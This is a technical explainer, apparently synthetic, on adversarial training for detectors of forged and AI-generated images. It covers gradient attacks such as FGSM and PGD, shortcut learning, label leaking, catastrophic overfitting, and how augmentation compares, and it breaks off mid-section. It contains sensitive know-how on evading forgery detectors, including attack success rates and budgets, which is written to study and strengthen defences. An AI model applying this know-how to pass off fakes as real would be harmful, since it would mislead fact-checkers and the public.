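# Adversarial training for detectors of forged and AI-generated media: when it helps and when it teaches new shortcuts

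## What do forensic detectors learn, and what does adversarial training change?

A forensic detector is a classifier that labels an image, video or recording as real or fake. A social network might run one on every profile photo its users upload, and a fact-checker might run one on a single suspicious picture. Most detectors are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that an analyst wrote. In adversarial training, the developer supplements the ordinary real and fake examples with samples deliberately altered so that the network misclassifies them, and gives each its correct label. Developers do this to make the detector harder to fool and to help it recognise forgeries from tools not represented in its training data.

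### How a detector learns, and from what

Training starts with samples labelled 0 for real or 1 for fake. The network turns each sample into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower the loss. After training, the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which a score counts as fake.

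Four public collections supply much of the material. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 YouTube videos altered with face-manipulation tools, and now covers four forgery methods. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) contains 5,639 face-swap videos of celebrities, all made with a single method, which makes it a common test for detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The ProGAN set, from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), holds 720,000 training images, and all its fakes come from that one early generator. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs 1.33 million photographs with 1.35 million images from eight generators. In the paper's tests, a standard network trained on one of the eight, Stable Diffusion 1.4, reached 99.9% accuracy on that generator but 54.9% on Midjourney, where guessing gives 50%.

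The training loss doesn't specify which difference between real and fake the network should use, and there are several. One comes from the way many image generators work at low resolution and then enlarge, or upsample, the result. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) analyses a common upsampling method that inserts zeros between the pixels and then smooths them over. Inserting zeros copies the small image's frequency spectrum into the high frequencies of the large one, and whatever the smoothing doesn't remove appears as a faint checkerboard. Stronger smoothing blurs the picture, which is also easy to spot. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of the StyleGAN generator with different upsampling methods. The more elaborate methods gave smoother spectra, which is fairly direct evidence that upsampling causes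 the trace.

Face swaps offer a different cue. The tool fabricates only the face, leaving a blending boundary where the new pixels meet the old ones. A detector can learn to find this boundary. *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (Wang, Guo and Zuo, 2021) describes one method, Face X-ray, that trains the network to predict it explicitly.

Noise residuals are what remains of an image after a filter removes its visible content. A camera sensor leaves its own pattern in these residuals, and forgery disturbs that pattern. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) benchmarks five detectors. One of them, SRM, analyzes noise residuals with learnable filters. Another, SPSL, looks for distortions that upsampling and blending leave in the phase of the frequency spectrum.

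All of these are low-level cues, mostly invisible to a viewer. Detectors can instead look for semantic errors, such as odd blinking, an inconsistent head pose or a missing pulse. Carlini and Farid (2020) note in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* that low-level methods catch what the eye misses but struggle with new datasets and with resized or re-encoded files. Some recent benchmarks test the detection of semantic errors separately. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses one that post-processes both real and fake images to disrupt the low-level cues while leaving the semantic inconsistencies in place.

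### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, and the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan.

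Detectors have a similar problem with file formats. The real photographs in GenImage are JPEG files, which lose detail in compression, and the fakes are PNG files, which lose none. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a detector trained on such data was partly detecting JPEG compression. Compressing the fakes made them pass as real, but compression could have erased the traces of generation. So they also tested uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces. The detector labelled 80.45% of them real, compared with 94.84% after light JPEG compression (quality 95) and 100% at quality 60. When they removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data, accuracy on unseen generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two standard networks.

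Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They trained three copies of a detector on matched real and fake images, the first with random JPEG compression on both classes, the second with only the real images compressed, and the third with only the fakes compressed. They then measured how far, and in which direction, compression shifted each detector's scores. The first detector's scores barely moved except under very strong compression, while the second's shifted towards "real" and the third's towards "fake". An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and measures accuracy, gives nearly the same result for the second and third detectors, so it doesn't reveal that they fail in opposite directions. Ricker and colleagues therefore distinguish bias, which shifts scores towards one class, from lack of robustness,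 where the loss of evidence makes scores less certain for both classes. They tested six published detectors, and each showed bias under at least one of compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to grey.

The format problem can also distort test results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a method whose results on GenImage seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression. The real images had already been JPEG-compressed once, so compressing them again affected them less than the generated images at first.

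Detectors can also learn shortcuts from traces of AI processing. Diffusion-based inpainting tools, which fill in a selected region of a photo, usually pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This slightly dulls high frequencies everywhere, including the parts nobody edited. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, pasted the original pixels back outside the edited region and left the generated content unchanged. One strong detector fell from 94.2% accuracy to 55.4%, and the commercial service Hive fell from 91.4% to 54.8%. The autoencoder trace is evidence that software has processed the image, and it may be a good cue for a wholly generated picture, but it is a shortcut when the task is to tell whether part of a picture is fabricated.

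Cleaning up the data helps, but it can leave a narrower version of the same problem. One popular method makes the fakes by running the real images through an autoencoder, so that real and fake images share content, size and format. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that this makes the detector depend on the traces of that one decoder.

### Adversarial examples

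An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a given model misclassify it. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), caps the change to any pixel or audio sample. With ε = 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Serrano and colleagues chose 9/255 after checking by eye which changes were imperceptible.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

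$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction, in a single step.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has about 150,000 inputs.

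Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, S is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π brings the result back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Because PGD adjusts its direction at each step, it usually finds more damaging inputs than FGSM does. In the benchmark by Serrano and colleagues, PGD fooled undefended detectors in 99.6% of cases and FGSM did so in 71.7%.

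Those figures assume a white-box attacker, one who has the detector's weights. An attacker without the weights can train or download a surrogate model and craft examples against it, and these often fool the detector too. When detectors of different architectures had all been trained on the same dataset, PGD examples crafted on one fooled the others 89.8% of the time.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

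$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution that the samples and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, which for detectors is normally every change within ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases the loss for a given sample and the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked sample instead of the original. In practice, the program draws a batch, holds the weights fixed while PGD or FGSM perturbs each sample, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, with the labels unchanged.

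No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that PGD comes about as close to the worst case as a gradient-based attack can. If an attack falls short of the worst case, training against it gives less protection than the formula implies.

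Many developers keep clean samples in the mix, because a detector that only ever sees perturbed media may do worse on ordinary files. Wang and colleagues write the mixed form as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \Big[ L(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \cdot \max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

where D is now the actual training set and λ sets how much the attacked copy counts against the clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an equal weighting, and reported no search for a better one.

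Both formulas put the current θ inside the maximum, so the examples should change whenever the weights do. Recomputing them at every step is called online adversarial training. With ten PGD steps, each update needs roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. A static adversarial set takes less computation because the developer computes it once against a fixed model and reuses it throughout training. Serrano and colleagues used static sets. They crafted examples against detectors trained only on clean data, built training sets of 80% clean and 20% adversarial samples, and trained new detectors on them from scratch.

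Training on a static set of adversarial examples solves a different problem from the one in the formula. The perturbations are the worst case for the old weights, so training on them does not ensure that the new detector resists perturbations aimed at it. The examples can also share a recognisable pattern, which the detector may learn instead of the signs of forgery.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the mix of real and fake samples in the test. Balanced accuracy removes the dependence on the mix by averaging the accuracy on reals and the accuracy on fakes, but the average can still hide a large gap between the two. In the inpainting experiment above, the detector that fell to 55.4% caught only 11.4% of the edited images, while its real recall, the share of real images it correctly called real, works out at about 99%.

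AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake sample as more fake than a random real one. It needs no threshold. Chance is 50%, and a value well below that means the detector usually ranks real samples as more fake than fake ones. The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples that the detector misclassifies. Mavali and colleagues leave it out of their results because a high rate can come from a strong attack or from a detector that was already poor on clean samples. The rate is best read alongside clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unattacked samples.

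### Two aims that papers often merge

Resistance to attackers is the older aim. Before deepfakes, analysts studied counter-forensics, the deliberate hiding of editing traces, and Böhme and Kirchner wrote a book chapter on it in 2013. Barni and colleagues responded with "adversary-aware" detectors. In 2016 and 2017 they worked on detecting double JPEG compression, a possible sign that someone has edited and re-saved a photo, and retrained their detectors on attacked samples. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) explains that they concentrated on the most powerful attacks because they expected a detector that recognised those to recognise milder processing too. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) found that most attacks targeted particular techniques and most counter-measures targeted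 a single attack. In 2020 Carlini and Farid used gradient-based attacks against the detector trained on the ProGAN set. Changing only the lowest bit of pixel values cut its AUC from about 95% to 0.05%, and adversarial examples made using a weaker surrogate model cut it to 22%. The average perturbation lined up with the 8 × 8 grid of JPEG compression, and the two researchers suspected, but did not confirm, that a JPEG artefact in the training data was partly to blame. They also doubted that adversarial training alone would give meaningful protection.

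The detector they broke generalised well by the standards of its day. It recognised images from ten generators it had never seen and coped with blur and compression, but this gave it no resistance to an attacker. Newer detectors have the same weakness. Mavali and colleagues tested four on images that included output from GPT-4o, and their strongest surrogate-based attack cut the average AUC from 87.5% to roughly zero.

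Work such as that of Wang and colleagues made generalisation to unseen forgery methods an explicit goal of adversarial training. They imagine an adversary that keeps refining the training fakes and removing the obvious artefacts, so that the detector has to find subtler and more durable ones. This is a reasonable hope, but the objective does not guarantee it, because the inner maximum covers only slightly altered copies of the training samples, and a fake from a new generator is far from all of them. Wang and colleagues concede that adversarial training barely helps with normal test data in ordinary image classification. They therefore replaced added noise with an adversarially chosen blur, which can remove the fragile high-frequency traces that detectors rely on.

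The benchmark by Serrano and colleagues measures both aims on the same five detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The table gives percentages averaged over the five detectors. FPBA attacks the frequency spectrum as well as the pixels. The attack success rates cover all three attacks, with examples crafted on the same architecture as the target.

| Training data | Clean AUC, FaceForensics++ | Clean AUC, Celeb-DF | Attack success, FaceForensics++ | Attack success, Celeb-DF |
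| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean only | 95.4 | 79.8 | 85.7 | 53.0 |
| With PGD examples | 95.5 | 81.7 | 20.2 | 58.4 |
| With FGSM examples | 94.9 | 82.5 | 31.5 | 66.1 |
| With FPBA examples | 94.9 | 81.9 | 28.6 | 47.5 |

Training with FGSM examples raised the detectors' AUC on clean videos from Celeb-DF, the unseen dataset, by 2.7 points, but it also raised attack success there by 13 points. PGD examples cut attack success on FaceForensics++, the familiar dataset, by about three quarters, but improved clean AUC on Celeb-DF by less than two points. Only FPBA training improved both measures on Celeb-DF. The two measures may diverge partly because AUC ignores the decision threshold and attack success does not, so a detector can rank samples better and still misclassify more of them. The test examples were generated from the original detectors, not the retrained ones, so the drop to 20.2%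 on FaceForensics++ doesn't show how often an adaptive attack designed against the retrained detector would succeed.

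## Why can a detector learn the attack instead of the forgery?

A detector that resists the attacks in its training set may have found signs of forgery that survive a small perturbation. It may also have learned to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. Both strategies lower the training loss, so training doesn't favour the one the developer wants. Forensic experiments show that detectors pick up the artefacts of particular attacks. Most of the detailed evidence on how this happens comes from general image classification, especially on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (a larger set with 1,000 classes).

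### A linear example

Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and real and fake ones differ only in a faint fixed pattern t, which is +1 brightness level at half of the pixels and −1 at the other half. Fakes contain t, and real images contain its negative. Everything else in the image acts as noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 30 levels. This is a heavy simplification, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and forgery traces vary from image to image.

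The best detector for such data projects the image onto the pattern:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} t_i\, x_i$$

The pattern adds 10,000 to the score of a fake and subtracts 10,000 from that of a real image. The noise is independent across pixels, so its standard deviation in the score grows only with the square root of the number of pixels and is 30 × √10,000 = 3,000. The mean score of each clean class is therefore 3.3 standard deviations from zero, and the rule "fake if s is above zero" misclassifies about one clean image in 2,300.

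An attacker with a budget of 8 levels subtracts 8t from a fake, which is what FGSM does to this model. The score moves by 80,000, to −70,000, which is 23 standard deviations on the wrong side. A real image attacked in the same way ends up at +70,000. No clean image scores near these values. Once the developer adds attacked images to the training set, reversing the label whenever the score is more than 40,000 from zero becomes a very accurate rule. A small network can express this rule, although a linear classifier can't.

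| Image | Score | Original rule | Retrained rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean fake | +10,000 | fake | fake |
| Clean real | −10,000 | real | real |
| Fake, old attack of 8 levels | −70,000 | real (wrong) | fake |
| Real image, old attack of 8 levels | +70,000 | fake (wrong) | real |
| Fake, new attack of 2 levels | −10,000 | real (wrong) | real (wrong) |
| Real image, new attack of 2 levels | +10,000 | fake (wrong) | fake (wrong) |

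The retrained rule makes almost no errors on the old attack, but an attacker who knows about the rule can use a quarter of the budget to give a fake the same pattern as clean real images. No rule based on this pattern alone could resist this attack, because a change of two levels is enough to turn a fake's pattern into a real image's.

Recomputing the attack may not reveal the problem. Near a clean fake, the retrained rule has the same slope as the original, so FGSM again moves the full 8 levels in the same direction, lands at −70,000 and fails. PGD with steps of 2 levels, however, succeeds on its first step. Online adversarial training with full-size FGSM steps could therefore settle on the reversal rule and still appear to succeed.

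*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar effect in ImageNet classifiers. Networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they recommended drawing ε at random for each image. In the linear example, random draws would include attacks of about 2 levels, and the reversal rule would stop working during training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used a version of this rule in forensics, in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, after adversarial training failed to converge on detectors of AI-generated images. They found that white-box attacks push real and fake images into well-separated clusters and leave the detector abnormally confident. Their training-free defence measures the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the detector is very sure and high when it is undecided, and reverses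 the label whenever the entropy falls outside a normal range. They then tested this rule against two adaptive attacks, one of them PGD with a budget of only 1/255. Accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, was between 14% and 37% across four detectors and two datasets. Adding a second stage, which blurs, crops and flips the image and checks how much the prediction changes, raised the averages to between 58% and 91%. However, they had designed both attacks to get past the entropy rule, not the second stage. The experiment shows that the signal exists in real detectors and that a weaker attack removes it, but it doesn't show that a retrained detector will learn label reversal on its own.

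### One-sided attacks

Most attackers want a fake to pass as real, so a developer might perturb only the fakes in the training set. Every perturbed training image then has the label "fake", so the detector can predict that label from the perturbation alone.

In the linear example, the training data would then contain clean real images at −10,000, clean fakes at +10,000 and attacked fakes at −70,000. The rule "fake if the score is above zero or below −40,000" fits all of them. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can still attack it to move its score to +70,000, and the detector will label it fake, as the original did. The new detector will also flag a genuine photograph if someone adds the pattern's negative, which would have made the photograph look more real to the original detector. The developer will miss both problems if the test set also perturbs only fakes. Finding them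 requires measuring real recall on perturbed real images.

The closest forensic evidence is a compression experiment by Ricker and colleagues, in which a detector trained with compression on the fakes alone learned to treat compression as a sign of forgery. Adversarial perturbations could plausibly have the same effect, and more strongly, because the attack concentrates its changes where the detector is most sensitive. This is still a prediction, since there seems to be no published experiment that compares matched detectors trained with attacks on fakes alone and with attacks on both real and fake media.

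### Label leaking

Perturbing both classes removes the link between "perturbed" and "fake", but the direction of the perturbation can still reveal the label, because FGSM uses the correct label to choose that direction. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They trained an ImageNet classifier on batches in which half the images were FGSM examples, recomputed at every step. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked with ε = 8/255, even though the attack is meant to cause errors. They called this label leaking, and counted a label as leaked when the model classified an image correctly if the attack used the true label but incorrectly if it didn't.

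"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attributes label leaking, in which a model infers the correct label from the attack's changes to the image, to the simplicity of one-step attacks. These attacks apply a predictable transformation that the network can recognise. The effect was absent with iterative attacks, which produce more varied changes, and with attacks that don't use the true label. When the model was trained and tested with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the model thinks least likely, accuracy was lower on attacked images (73.4%) than on clean ones (77.3%). Leaking can also be too slight to notice. An older classifier of handwritten digits leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

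Later work qualifies this account. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step examples. In some of the networks trained for the paper, small steps in the direction that should have raised the loss slightly lowered it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after one-step training collapses, the label information in some images' perturbations can transfer to other images.

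Label leaking should be harder to prevent in a forensic detector than it was on ImageNet, because a detector has only two classes. The least likely class is always the one the detector didn't predict, so pushing towards it is the same as pushing away from the prediction. If the detector is right on 99% of its training images, the perturbation still encodes the true label for those images. Iterative attacks may not help much either, since they were among the white-box attacks that produced separate clusters in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This argument is based on how the attacks work, and nobody seems to have measured label leaking in a detector directly.

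A static adversarial set makes the cue easier to learn because each image keeps the same perturbation, which carries information about its label, throughout training. "Unlearnable" data is a close parallel. Someone adds a small perturbation to every training image to stop others from training a useful model on the data. The labels remain correct, but the network learns the perturbations instead of the pictures. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version with one pattern per class and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 9.85% accuracy on clean images, where guessing gives 10%. Adversarial training on the same images gave 86.32%, presumably because perturbations that keep changing prevent the network from relying on the fixed ones. This suggests that fixed perturbations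 are more to blame than adversarial training itself.

Including clean images should prevent such a total failure, because the network can't classify them by their perturbations, but it can still use the shortcut on the attacked images. Serrano and colleagues, who mixed clean images into their static sets, concluded from their attack-by-attack results that detectors can "learn from the artifact of one attack" without gaining the same protection against others. They suspected that overfitting to these artefacts also explains why attacks on Celeb-DF sometimes succeeded more often after adversarial training, but they didn't test this. Their results also don't show whether the detectors used the direction of the perturbation or some other feature of it.

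### Catastrophic overfitting

In online adversarial training with one-step attacks, a network can grow more robust for a while, then suddenly lose nearly all resistance to multi-step attacks, usually within a single pass through the data. This is called catastrophic overfitting. The network still classifies the one-step training examples correctly, so the collapse doesn't show up in the training log.

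Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the directions chosen by the training attack and by PGD went from closely aligned (cosine 0.82) to unrelated (cosine 0).

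Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, little pushes the weights back once they begin to drift. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on validation data drops sharply. This prevented the collapse in every run of a training method designed for the purpose, but it failed with plain FGSM training, where the average itself drifts.

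The structure of the training data can cause the collapse. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added a simple class-specific pattern to each CIFAR-10 image and varied its strength β. They used budgets ε of 4/255 and 6/255, at which FGSM training on the original images doesn't collapse. With the patterns added, training collapsed when β was close to ε. When β was much smaller, the network didn't use the pattern, and when β was much larger, it could classify by the pattern alone and remain robust.

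The networks were tested on images with the right patterns, with no patterns and with the patterns of other classes to see which features they used. The network trained without attacks used only the patterns. The one trained with PGD used both the patterns and the picture content, because the patterns alone weren't robust enough. The one trained with FGSM also used both at first, but it collapsed around the eighth pass through the data and used only the patterns from then on.

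They argue that to combine an easy cue with harder ones, the network has to become more nonlinear, which makes the loss surface around each image curve more sharply. FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear within the budget. When the curvature becomes too great, FGSM steps no longer find damaging inputs, so training stops pushing the network to be robust and it returns to the easy cue. By the end, the FGSM network's curvature was about 100 times that of the PGD network. To test this explanation, they removed the part of each picture that overlapped with the added patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of β and ε caused a collapse.

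Later work supports the general picture but differs on details. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a model's output. After training with a budget of 16/255, their FGSM network classified 76.6% of FGSM images correctly and none of the PGD images. They suspected that the perturbations within each class shared a weak pattern, so they added a penalty to discourage such patterns. The collapse disappeared, and accuracy under ten-step PGD ended at 34%. This is good evidence that class-wide patterns matter, though the penalty could also have stabilised training for some other reason. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that, after the collapse, a network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

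Forensic data might be prone to this failure because it contains many faint cues that predict the label almost perfectly. But the reasoning of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggests that the danger would come from cues about as strong as the attack budget, so a trace of one pixel level would be too weak to cause the failure under an attack of 8 levels. One of their remedies, removing high frequencies from the images, prevented the failure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but not at 16/255. It would suit detectors badly, since they may need those frequencies to detect traces of upsampling.

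Serrano and colleagues report no catastrophic overfitting in their five detectors, but they base this on clean AUC, which is a poor guide because clean accuracy can rise during a collapse, as it did in Pan's experiment. Their static sets also make this type of collapse unlikely, since it depends on an attack that keeps adapting to the current weights. Catastrophic overfitting is well established in general image classification, but how often it occurs in detectors trained online with FGSM is unknown.

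### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model appears robust because an attack fails to find the inputs that would fool it, though they still exist. Networks are usually in this state after catastrophic overfitting. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that one-step training can reach a degenerate solution in which small irregularities in the loss surface near each training image obscure which changes would fool the model. Training on one-step examples then lowers the loss by weakening the attack, without making the model any harder to fool.

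One symptom is a large gap in accuracy between attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples, and it reached 74.5% accuracy against that attack at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy against an iterative version was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Even an iterative attack can miss the problem if it is slightly too weak. In Pan's collapsing network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking it. Pan suggests that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the loss shrinks almost to nothing, so a short search stalls.

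Even a longer search for adversarial examples can fail. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Multi-step PGD could no longer fool the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack, could.

Masking is easy to confuse with recognising an attack's artefacts, and the two can occur together. A detector that has learned an artefact may fail on new examples computed against it, while a masked detector can withstand them if the method of computing them is weak. The benchmark by Serrano and colleagues can reveal only whether a detector has learned artefacts, because its test examples were computed against the original detectors, so it provides no evidence either way on masking in forensic detectors.

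### Greater reliance on spurious features

The mechanisms so far involve attacks that are too predictable or too weak. Adversarial training can also strengthen a shortcut when the attack works as intended, because a shortcut is sometimes harder to perturb than the evidence the developer wants the detector to use.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this in a linear regression with two groups of inputs. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. For this model, the inner maximum of adversarial training has an exact solution:

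$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

Training against an attack amounts to adding a penalty on the model's weights, which depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. If the attack is limited by the overall size of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), spreading the weights over more features lowers the penalty, so the model starts to use spurious ones. Detector studies usually limit the change to each input value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). The penalty is then ε, the largest change allowed, times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so relying on it adds little to the penalty. In this analysis, training against ℓ∞ attacks increased reliance on spurious features only when they were larger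 in scale than the core features.

Forensic data can easily meet that condition. Suppose that, in the linear example, the fakes are also 10 levels brighter than mid-grey on average and the real images 10 levels darker. Total brightness, measured from mid-grey, then averages +100,000 for fakes and −100,000 for real images. An attack of 8 levels can shift the total by only 80,000, which leaves the average image 20,000, or 6.7 standard deviations, on the correct side of zero. The trace of forgery can't survive the same attack. A detector that solves the adversarial training problem perfectly will therefore classify by brightness, even if the brightness difference is an accident of data collection.

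Moayeri and colleagues tested this on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or a random class and measured how much accuracy fell with the random ones. Nine of the ten networks trained with an overall budget depended more on the background than ordinary networks did, compared with five of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget. On a task that separates land birds from water birds, where most training pictures showed each bird in its usual habitat, the counts were ten and six. So the per-pixel budgets common in forensics produce the effect in only some networks. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which is rarely true of an image.

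In the same study, the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that was correlated with their class. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks did under attack, provided that the test images had the tint as well. Robustness may therefore not be a reliable sign of good features, and a detector could likewise owe some of its robustness to a shortcut.

No one appears to have repeated these tests on forensic detectors, for instance by breaking the link between brightness and label before and after adversarial training. The limited indirect evidence weakly suggests that adversarial training does not increase reliance on shortcuts. If it had made the detectors tested by Serrano and colleagues much more dependent on quirks of FaceForensics++, their clean AUC on Celeb-DF should have fallen, but it rose slightly. However, both datasets consist of face videos, so this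 comparison would not reveal a shortcut that works in both.

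## Do adversarial perturbations help more than blur, compression and noise?

Most developers already apply random blur, JPEG compression or noise to their training images, which takes little computation. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so it is worthwhile only if it improves a detector more than these random changes do. In the most direct comparison, from 2021, adversarial perturbations, especially adversarially chosen blur, helped more when the test fakes came from an unfamiliar forgery method. But the conventional augmentations in that comparison were weak, and no later study seems to have settled the question.

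### How blur and JPEG compression became standard

The practice spread after *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, in which a standard network trained only on ProGAN images was tested on images from ten other tools. Each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred, with a Gaussian blur up to 3 pixels wide, and then a 50% chance of being compressed, at a JPEG quality between 30 and 100. Average precision, a ranking score for which chance was 50%, rose from 72.2% to 88.2% on the generator BigGAN and from 67.0% to 98.1% on GauGAN. The test images had no added blur or compression, so the training did more than prepare the detector for damaged files.

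The benefit was uneven. On face swaps from FaceForensics++, average precision fell from 98.2% to 66.3%. On SAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution photos, it fell from 93.6% to 63.9%, probably because SAN leaves traces only in the high frequencies, which blur removes. The mean over all eleven test sets rose only from 90.1% to 90.8%. JPEG compression alone gave 93.0% and blur alone gave 84.4%, which is worse than no augmentation.

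These results also depend on small details. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and confirmed the general trend. Their program accidentally applied blur and JPEG compression together or not at all, whereas the original applied each independently. Average precision on the face swaps was 93.7% instead of 66.3%. When they corrected this, it dropped to 73.0%. Three runs of the corrected version ranged from 84.8% to 90.7% on another test set, so a gap of a few points on one dataset may be due to chance.

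Developers still use much the same recipe. *TwinD* (2026), a recent face-forgery detector, trains with JPEG compression and blur, and *SAIDO* (2025) applies JPEG compression and noise to every detector it compares. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) alternates compression and resizing up to five times to imitate the effect of people sharing and re-uploading a picture. Random compression also removes the shortcut of treating every PNG file as fake. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) recommends it for that reason but warns that it doesn't fix every weakness to post-processing.

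### An adversary that chooses where to blur

Wang and colleagues built on this recipe in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* by letting an adversary decide where to blur. Their method gives every pixel its own blur width, σ, and replaces the pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

$$x^{\text{adv}}_{i,j} = \sum_{u,v} G_{i,j}(u,v)\; x_{i+u,\,j+v}, \qquad G_{i,j}(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_{i,j}^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma_{i,j}^2}\right)$$

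The sum runs over a small square around the pixel, 9 × 9 in the main experiments. A large σ smooths that spot heavily, and a σ near zero leaves it alone. The map of widths starts with the same value everywhere, for instance 1 pixel, and then takes one step in the direction that raises the detector's loss:

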